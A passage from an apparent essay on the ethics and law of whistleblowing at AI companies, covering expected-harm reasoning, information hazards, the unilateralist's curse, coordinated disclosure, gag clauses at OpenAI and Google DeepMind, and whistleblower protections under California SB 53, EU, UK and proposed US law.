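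Help of this kind, like effective legal protection, strengthens the duty to report by making reporting less risky. If free legal advice is available and an engineer has never asked for it, she can't excuse her silence by saying that lawyers are too expensive. But the help has to arrive when she needs it, and compensation that a court awards after eight years doesn't pay next month's rent. If a government leaves people who report without help, some will have an excuse for staying silent that they would otherwise lack, and the government will be partly to blame.

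Money seems to affect whether people report. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Only 17 of the cases were in health care, but the difference is large, and worthless lawsuits were no more common there. Job protection alone may do less. After a 2002 law protected employees who reported corporate fraud, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%, though the later period had too few cases to prove that the law had failed.

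### Reports that an employer cannot trace

Anonymity protects an employee poorly when few people know the secret. If four engineers have seen a test result and an inspector arrives a week after one of them reports it, the company has only four people to suspect, even if the inspector never mentions a report.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that an auditor choose partly at random which organisation to inspect. A company could then never be sure whether an inspection resulted from a report or from chance. Their method guarantees that any single report changes the probability of any pattern of inspections by at most a small number, δ. Watching the inspections therefore raises the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone made that report by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1, a company that would otherwise guess correctly half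 the time will be right at most 55% of the time.

Richter and Kusner prove that the simplest method, following the reports on some occasions and picking at random on the others, is hardly better than picking at random every time. With ten companies and δ at 0.1, the auditor would choose the company with the most reports no more than 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They suggest instead that the auditor count the reports about each company since its last inspection, add random noise to the counts, and inspect the company with the highest total. The noise has to grow only slowly as the number of planned inspections rises, so a company with far more reports than the others will almost certainly be inspected. In their simulations, this worked much better than the simple method.

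Adding noise makes the counts less reliable, so when the true counts are close, the auditor may inspect a safe company and leave a dangerous one alone. The engineer also has to trust the auditor with her report, and her protection weakens each time she sends another. The guarantee covers only the choice of company, so an inspector may still give her away by immediately asking for the test result that four people have seen.

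The proposal helps least when she is the last person able to act. With δ at 0.1, her report can raise the chance of an inspection by at most ten percentage points, because a larger effect would make it too easy for the company to infer that she reported. If a dozen colleagues also reported the model, their combined effect could be far greater, but nobody else will. With the release due on Friday, she would probably do better to tell someone who will act on a single report, even if the company is then more likely to find out that she made it.

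## Uncertain danger and harm done by disclosure

The driver below the dam knows that the town will flood unless he warns the keeper, but the engineer at the AI company is less certain what her model will do. It may never hurt anyone, her colleagues disagree about how much damage it could do, and releasing it may be legal. Disclosure could also do harm, for example by giving attackers an idea. She can therefore do wrong by keeping quiet about a real danger or by revealing something she should have kept to herself.

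The duty to warn doesn't depend on anyone having broken the law. But an employee who reports a breach of a safety law can rely on a public decision about how much risk is acceptable. The engineer has only her own opinion that the risk is too high, and her managers disagree. She has no more right than they do to decide that for everyone else, which is a reason to take the question to someone with the authority to decide it, such as a regulator.

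### Two rules for a danger that may never happen

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the model to shut down hospital networks, killing 2,000 patients. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that a fault in the model will destroy an hour's work for each of 500 customers. If she reports either problem outside the company, she will break her promise and probably lose her job.

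One rule is to multiply the probability of the harm by its severity and compare the result with everything lost through disclosure. The expected toll of the possible attack is 20 deaths. If her report has an even chance of stopping the release, it saves ten lives on average, which far outweighs the loss of a job and a broken promise. The expected loss from the fault is 450 hours, and a report would save half of them, less than six weeks' work spread over hundreds of people. She should report the attack risk and can keep quiet about the fault.

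Another rule bases the duty to report on whether her evidence would convince an impartial expert that the harm will happen. The fault meets this test but the attack doesn't, because the expert will think it 99% likely that no attack takes place. If evidence were all that mattered, she would have to report the lost hours but not the danger to the hospitals. De George avoids requiring her to report the lost hours by adding that the harm must be serious, but on this reading of his fourth condition she still has no duty to mention the hospitals. That can't be right, because a mechanic who finds that an airliner has a 1% chance of crashing on its next flight must report it, even though he could never convince anyone that it will crash.

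The expected-harm rule has a different weakness. Anyone can make up a small probability of an enormous harm. A one-in-a-million chance that a model kills everyone on Earth comes to about 8,000 expected deaths, far more than in the hospital case. Without evidence, nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, though the second gives a thousandth as many expected deaths.

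The evidence test works better when applied to the estimate of risk than to the harm itself. The expert only has to believe that 1% is a reasonable estimate, not that criminals will attack the hospitals. The engineer can support part of her estimate with test results, and she can at least explain her guess about how many criminals will try. LeMessurier could also have met this test. Once an estimate passes, the expected-harm rule determines whether the risk is large enough to justify disclosure.

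Experts may still disagree about the estimate. If a colleague who has studied the same tests puts the chance of an attack at 0.01%, the average of the two figures is about 0.5%, or ten expected deaths. The geometric mean, which treats the estimates as ratios, is 0.1%, or two expected deaths. There is no agreed way to choose between these methods. The disagreement weakens her case for disclosure, but neither method makes the danger negligible, so her managers can't dismiss it just because someone's estimate is lower.

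### False alarms

If insiders report every danger that has a well-founded 1% chance of causing harm, no harm will follow about 99 of every 100 reports, even if no one acts on them. Regulators and readers may then stop listening. Suppose, for illustration, that each report not followed by harm makes a regulator 2% less likely to act on the next one. After 50 such reports, the regulator would be about 36% as likely to act as it was at the start. This would hurt people whom a later warning would have saved, so an insider has to count that loss when she decides whether to report.

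How much credibility she uses up depends on what she claims. If she says that criminals will attack hospitals, she will look foolish if a year passes without an attack. If she says that the model broke into 30 of 100 test networks and that the company plans to release it anyway, the regulator can repeat the tests next week, and whether she was right won't depend on what criminals do later. She should also state her 1% estimate, since people are less likely to feel misled when a danger doesn't occur if they were told it was improbable.

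Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest that a whistleblower office for AI could advise people who don't know whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Advice before a formal report could prevent some false alarms and encourage people whose evidence is better than they realise.

### When true information does harm

An accurate report can still cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

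The most obvious kind is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, in which specific details are dangerous. If the engineer published the commands that the model used to enter a network, attackers could copy them. But leaving out the details may not be enough. An idea hazard arises when the general idea is useful by itself. Bostrom points out that showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can help others to repeat it. News that a model can break into well-defended networks might persuade a hostile government to build such a model. Repeating what is already public can also create an attention hazard. Criminals could find out for themselves which hospitals run outdated software, but a newspaper story about the model's easiest targets would save them the search.

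Disclosure may also help the company's competitors. This mostly harms the company, but it may harm the public too if a less careful rival builds a similar model sooner.

Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger of disclosure. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. An adversary can even learn from a clumsy attempt at suppression that a secret is valuable. So the engineer should ask whether each fact would help an attacker do something he could not easily do already, rather than accept a general claim that the subject is too dangerous to discuss. The commands would help an attacker, but the fact that the company skipped its own safety tests probably would not, and it may be what the regulator most needs to know.

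### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 insiders know how the model breaks into networks, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. All 20 are careful and want only what is best for the public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why one of them may well publish it anyway.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an action, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. She acts if her estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, there is some probability p that her error is large enough to make the action look good. She therefore holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one of them acts is

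P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of the 20 insiders independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging disclosure to be right, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With one insider it would be 5%, and with five about 23%. Whoever most overestimates the benefits effectively makes the decision, just as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value often wins the auction.

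In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. One magazine's decision was enough to undo the secrecy that four governments had chosen, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

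The same arithmetic produces too little disclosure when any one person can block it. Suppose the 20 insiders have a warning that ought to go to a regulator, and they agree to send it only if everyone signs. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 64% chance that they send nothing. Or suppose a company requires staff complaints to pass through five managers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a justified one. A justified complaint would then be blocked 41% of the time.

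These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all 20 insiders rely on the same misleading test report, they will tend to be wrong together. If they are always wrong together, the chance that anyone wrongly discloses is only 5%.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

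The simplest way is for the insiders to share their evidence and reasoning. If they can't, each can ask what she would believe if she were the only one in favour of disclosure, since her decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, where the true values of actions vary about as much as people's errors do, this raises the threshold for disclosure. If estimates are typically off by ten lives, each of two insiders should disclose only if she expects to save more than about five lives, and each of four only if she expects to save more than about ten. The third way is for each insider to keep her own opinion but let the group decide, by following existing rules, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go.

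A vote is a poor guide if the voters share an interest. The 20 insiders may all own shares in the company and have helped to build the model. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have concluded that he should keep quiet. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good, and that most of those who kept the papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed. The post itself argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so the principle would only hold them back further.

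Bostrom and colleagues raise the Ellsberg case themselves. They reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the others, and that outsiders could be given a vote too. They also concede that the principle makes matters worse in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone. Giving outsiders a vote is a good answer in theory, since the patients have as much at stake as the shareholders. But the engineer can't ask outsiders without revealing the secret, and if she guesses their votes, she may assume that they agree with her.

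### Whether rashness or silence is the likelier mistake

Insiders who each wait for someone else to report, as in the volunteer's dilemma, make the opposite mistake to the one Bostrom and colleagues describe. Suppose disclosure is right, but fear and loyalty leave each of the 20 insiders only 2% likely to report. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, so the danger stays secret about two-thirds of the time.

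The engineer should find out whether her colleagues are silent because they think the model is safe or because they are afraid, so that she can judge which mistake she is more likely to make. Their opinion that the model is safe counts for more if they examined the tests independently, and for less if a delayed release would lower the value of their shares.

She should also ask whether anyone could correct her mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on for further testing, because later trials should catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are weak, as with rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he counted future AI under all three. Managers who use his argument against the engineer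 should apply it to themselves too. If several companies could each release a dangerous model, the first to do so may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Real whistleblowers seem to face strong pressure to stay silent. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40% to 80% of the 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker studied. But the sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing something, so it can't show how many others kept quiet or how many raised false alarms. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing, and exposing those seldom gives attackers anything useful. Silence is probably the more likely mistake when the secret is that a company has ignored its own tests, but rash disclosure may be more likely when the secret is a working method of attack and many people know it.

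### Telling an authority or telling the public

The engineer's choice of recipient affects both how much harm she prevents and how much she causes. Using invented figures for the hospital example, suppose a newspaper story has a 50% chance of stopping the release but adds a 0.3% chance that a reader builds a similar tool and kills 2,000 people. A confidential report to a capable regulator has a 40% chance of stopping the release and, because it might leak, adds a 0.03% chance of the same disaster. A weak regulator has only a 10% chance of stopping the release.

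| Recipient | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Capable regulator | 8 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Weak regulator | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

On these figures, she should go to the capable regulator, even though the newspaper is more likely to stop the release. If the only regulator is weak, going to the newspaper saves more lives. She could improve on both results by giving the newspaper a story that leaves out anything useful to attackers.

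Coordinated disclosure, a practice in computer security, was designed for much the same problem. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair, often about 90 days, before publishing. A proposal of June 2024 would adapt this practice to dual-use AI capabilities, which can be used to cause harm but may also help people defend themselves. Companies, outside testers and employees would report such capabilities to a coordinating office in the US government. The office would pass each report to the agencies and companies best able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out.

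The proposal includes a hypothetical case similar to the engineer's. A company finds, partway through training, that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinating office, which alerts the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result, the company tightens its security, and the two use the model to find weaknesses so that the infrastructure's owners can repair them. A year later a hostile state has a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

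A system like this would reduce the unilateralist's curse, because one mistaken insider would no longer decide for everyone. The office could check her claim, and if several of the 20 insiders wrote in, it could compare their reports. Insiders would also have less reason to wait for one another, since an unnecessary report would waste some of an official's time but would not help an attacker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says of whistleblowing in general that a clear process for reporting safely can improve accountability while limiting the exposure of trade secrets and the misuse of sensitive information.

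A real risk was enough to justify Dr Egdell's confidential report. A credible 1% risk to 2,000 patients is likewise enough to justify a report to such an office, but it may not justify a public one, especially if officials are still checking her results.

But the office could also make a mistake that keeps everyone else from learning of the danger. Its staff might lack the skill to repeat her tests or be too close to the company. If they don't pursue the matter, she should try another authority before the release.

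Security researchers usually publish a flaw if no authority will act, but it is doubtful that she should do the same. The details of a flaw do much less harm once the maker has repaired the program, but a method of attack that works on thousands of hospitals may remain useful for years. She can tell the public that the company intends to release a model that failed its safety tests, and that the authorities know, without explaining how the model gets into hospital systems.

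Sometimes the public needs to know at once, because people can protect themselves only if someone warns them. If boilers in people's homes may leak carbon monoxide tonight, the families need to be told to turn them off, and a confidential report that an official will read on Monday could come too late. Telling the families to turn off their boilers also gives attackers no information they can use.

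## Contract terms and legal protection at AI companies

The engineer at the AI company may know whom she ought to tell about her model but not what will happen to her if she does. That depends on her contract and on the law where she works. Both affect premise 4 because they change what she stands to lose. The law can also settle part of premise 5 by voiding the contract term she would have to break.

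### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. This was a much bigger threat than dismissal, which normally costs an employee only the equity they have not yet earned.

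Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, would not sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. After Vox reported the terms in May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and allowed the company to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

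A promise obtained by threatening to take away what someone has already earned carries much less moral weight than the chemist's promise, which her company paid for. If OpenAI had plainly told employees about these terms when they joined, it could fairly have answered that they accepted the equity on that basis. Instead, it left the terms in the small print of its corporate documents.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for reporting. Either requirement would probably violate Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also wrote to Altman about the alleged restrictions,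 according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The complainants relied on a rule made to protect investors because no federal whistleblower law addressed dangerous AI models.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses. It acknowledged the same month that some of its severance agreements had contained them, and said that it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

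### The Google DeepMind clause

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said she was in principle not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also just resigned, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 and complained that it made no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch had already objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, without result.

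Other British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. On 30 October a Google executive told them internally that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had updated its terms for new hires so that the clause no longer binds them after they leave. The new terms can still forbid them to criticise the company while they work there, and earlier contracts have not changed.

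Some employees want Google to delete the clause from those contracts too. One of them, quoted by NDTV from the *Washington Post*, argued that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". That may be unfair to whoever drafted it, since companies copy standard terms without much thought, but the argument is still a good reason to remove the clause. If Google does not mean to enforce it, the company loses almost nothing by releasing everyone from it in writing, as OpenAI largely did in 2024. An executive's internal statement gives researchers less security, because the executive's successor may disagree and researchers may have trouble holding the company to the statement.

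There is some evidence that unenforceable terms keep people quiet. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees do not know this.

British law makes the clause void only where it would stop a protected disclosure, which has to convey information tending to show a crime, a danger or one of a few other failures. A former researcher who says that Google should not sell AI to armies is giving an opinion, and a court could hold that the law does not protect it. Google's decision not to enforce the clause therefore matters to people like Liguori, but it changes little for an engineer who wants to warn a regulator that a model endangers lives, because the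 clause could not lawfully have stopped her.

### What the companies promise

The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to make four commitments. The companies would not forbid or punish criticism about risks, and they would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would also let current and former employees discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting had failed.

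OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises that employees may go to government agencies. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from the same month promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Google says that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated internal channels. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's met the letter's last request, which would have required a company to tolerate the publication of its secrets.

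The companies' refusal on that point is understandable, because an employee can be wrong about whether other ways of reporting have failed, and the secret may be a method of attack. But a company could have accepted the request with an exception for details that attackers could use.

Policies like these help an employee who wants to report internally, but they make it harder for her to claim that reporting outside the company was her last resort. If an anonymous message can reach the board by tomorrow, she should normally send one first. The policies protect her less well when the board is the problem, because the company writes them, investigates the complaint and can change the rules later.

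### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies, but a salesperson who reads her report does not, nor does an outside contractor.

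A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act, if she has reasonable cause to believe it. She may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but the Act does not list the press.

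The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. One incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight.

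Suppose the engineer fears that criminals will use her model to shut down hospital networks. Her report probably fits the definition if they pick a target and the model does everything else, but probably not if they direct the model at every step, even though the same patients would die. The Act counts a model's help with weapons as catastrophic but not its help with hacking.

SB 53 protects reports of danger only above the catastrophic threshold, but it also protects reports that the developer has broken the Act. Sayidali and colleagues leave out the second kind when they write that the law protects safety disclosures only above that threshold. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the company promises in its plan to run certain tests before release and then skips them, an engineer can report this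 without having to show how many people the model might kill.

SB 53 is stricter than most laws about contracts because it prohibits developers from making a rule or contract that would prevent a protected report, whether or not they try to enforce it. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

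### The European Union

Since August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive covers workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors, volunteers and shareholders, so it would include both the sales colleague and the contractor whom SB 53 leaves out. To be protected, people need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and that the directive covers it.

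Whistleblowers may report a breach that has already happened or is very likely to happen. A breach includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. They can report within the company, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a model's provider can report anonymously in any official EU language. The Office can also use the tool to ask them questions without learning who they are.

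Under Article 15 of the directive, an employee who has reported to an authority may go to the press if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She does not have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She may also go public at once if the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because it is colluding with the company, or if reporting to it would expose her to retaliation.

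Three months is too long to wait if the model comes out on Friday, so the engineer would have to rely on the exception for danger. She has a good argument if the model's files will be put on the internet, because nobody can recall them afterward. The argument is weaker if customers can reach the model only through the company's servers, since the company can switch it off.

Nobody can waive these rights by contract. An employee who reports as the directive requires is also not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. But the directive works through the laws of the member states, so although a researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, she is unlikely to get her job back through a European court if she is fired for it.

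### The United Kingdom

Sections 43A to 43L of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protect workers in every industry, including former workers, agency staff and some contractors. The worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties, and danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law.

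The conditions become stricter the further the information goes from the employer. A worker who tells her employer needs only the reasonable belief just described. To tell a regulator on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true and that the regulator deals with such matters. The second condition is awkward for AI because Britain has no general AI regulator. Unlike a danger to medical devices, a model that can break into any network does not clearly fall to any one regulator.

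Under section 43H, a worker may tell anyone, including a newspaper, about an exceptionally serious failure. She must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances, especially in choosing whom to tell. She doesn't have to report internally first. But if she gave a reporter the commands that the model used to enter a hospital's network, a tribunal could easily find that she had acted unreasonably. Section 43G also allows wider disclosure of less serious failures, but on further conditions, such as that she has already told her employer or reasonably fears retaliation if she does.

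Section 43J voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, and it applies to the DeepMind clause even though the clause does not mention it. Unlike SB 53, Section 43J does not forbid employers from writing such a term, so a company can keep one in its contracts without breaking the section.

### Bills in Congress

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, is still a bill. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect AI companies' current and former employees and independent contractors when they report AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger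 to the public.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss as possible recipients of a protected report. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay. The company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against her for making the report or force her claim into private arbitration.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, and the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's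 *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Senator Tim Kaine expects the defence bill to be settled at the same time as the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 1 December members were still arguing over what to put in the defence bill, including rules on chip exports. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

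The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft, would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. It defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, split it into several bills. They put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to Trahan's office, that bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

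If Congress displaced SB 53 without protecting whistleblowers at least as well, some employees in California would lose a right they have now. By December, as Lau and colleagues note, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

| Law | Who is covered | What may be reported | To whom | Contrary contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
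| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can act | Forbidden |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, applicants, contractors, volunteers, shareholders | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act | Company, national authority, AI Office; the public under Article 15 | No effect |
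| UK, Employment Rights Act | Workers, former workers, agency staff, some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, danger to health or safety, and some other failures | Employer, listed regulators; anyone, on stricter conditions | Void |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, Justice Department, employer | Unenforceable |

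### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect reports of lawbreaking. The 22 groups that wrote to the Senate supporting Grassley's bill pointed out that AI insiders have often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The engineer is in that position if no rule forbids her company from releasing the model.

A standard of reasonable belief protects a whistleblower who makes a sensible mistake, but it will not fill the gap by itself. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer had reported that a colleague told students he hoped for an attack on London like that of 11 September 2001. The lecturer thought this was the crime of incitement to religious hatred, which did not yet exist in English law. The Court of Appeal held that he could still claim protection, because his belief only had to be reasonable. But an engineer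 who has asked a lawyer and learned that the release is legal can't reasonably believe that it is a crime, so under a law that covers only illegal conduct, she would be safer if she had not asked.

A "substantial and specific danger" standard lets an employee report a danger even when it involves no crime. US federal employees have had this protection for decades. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe, and the government dismissed her. Although the shortage was not a crime, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, and she won her job back the next year. In such cases the courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be.

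These questions are closer to the expected-harm rule than to a requirement to prove that harm will happen. The 2,000 patients and the release on Friday would strengthen the engineer's case, though the 1% chance of an attack would weaken it. She could not be sure of winning, but she should name the model, the kind of network it entered and how often it succeeded, because a general fear that AI is becoming too powerful would not be specific enough.

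New York already protects private employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or public body. The engineer would therefore be better protected there than in most other states, although she would normally have to try to tell her employer first.

SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but adds its catastrophic threshold, which can exclude the greater expected harm. Suppose one model will almost certainly cause 40 deaths, while another has a 1% chance of causing 2,000. The first danger has about twice the expected toll but falls below California's threshold, while an employee who reported the second might be protected if a court considered 1% a material risk. The proposed federal standard has no minimum number of victims and could cover both.

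British law covers lawful dangers too. The Act protects information tending to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about breaches of legal duty, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. Even if it means the same here, a 1% chance of an attack could still qualify, because the danger has to be probable, not the injury. A passenger on an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing is certainly in danger, even though the plane will probably land safely.

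European law addresses the gap by making more dangers illegal. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include serious foreseeable harm to public health or safety. A company that releases a model in Europe knowing it can disable hospitals, and does nothing to prevent this, has probably broken that duty. But if the company made a reasonable effort and the engineer thinks the remaining risk is still too high, she may have no breach to report. A model that the company uses only internally may also fall outside the Act.

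### What protection leaves out

Legal protection mostly helps after the employee has already been harmed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think it is almost impossible for anyone to prove that the dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

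Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger laws, see three gaps in the federal bills. The bills would stop a company from enforcing a silencing agreement against a whistleblower, but would not punish it for making people sign one. The SEC can punish companies for this under Rule 21F-17, and one such case in 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. The bills also leave out unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off. Finally, they do not clearly forbid a company from taking back a whistleblower's equity or blocking her from selling it. Employees of private companies can often sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges, so a company could punish a whistleblower severely without firing her or cutting her salary.

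The last gap is the most relevant to premise 4. Double back pay would do little to compensate an engineer who lost $2 million in shares if the court decides that it can't determine what a private company's shares were worth.

These laws place the legal duties on companies and don't require the engineer to report anything. Under SB 53, for instance, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A dangerous capability that she finds in testing is usually not an incident, because nobody has been hurt. But if an incident does occur and her managers decide not to report it, the company breaks the Act, and the law protects her if she reports that to the Attorney General.

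## When an AI company employee is the last resort

The laws on AI whistleblowing protect employees who report a danger but do not require anyone to report one. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known public appeal on the subject, does not claim that anyone must speak either. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it in June 2024. A month earlier, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* had listed eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks.

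### From a right to warn to a duty to warn

The signatories' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, possibly including human extinction.
2. AI companies know a great deal about these risks that outsiders do not, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.
3. Governments do not oversee the companies effectively.
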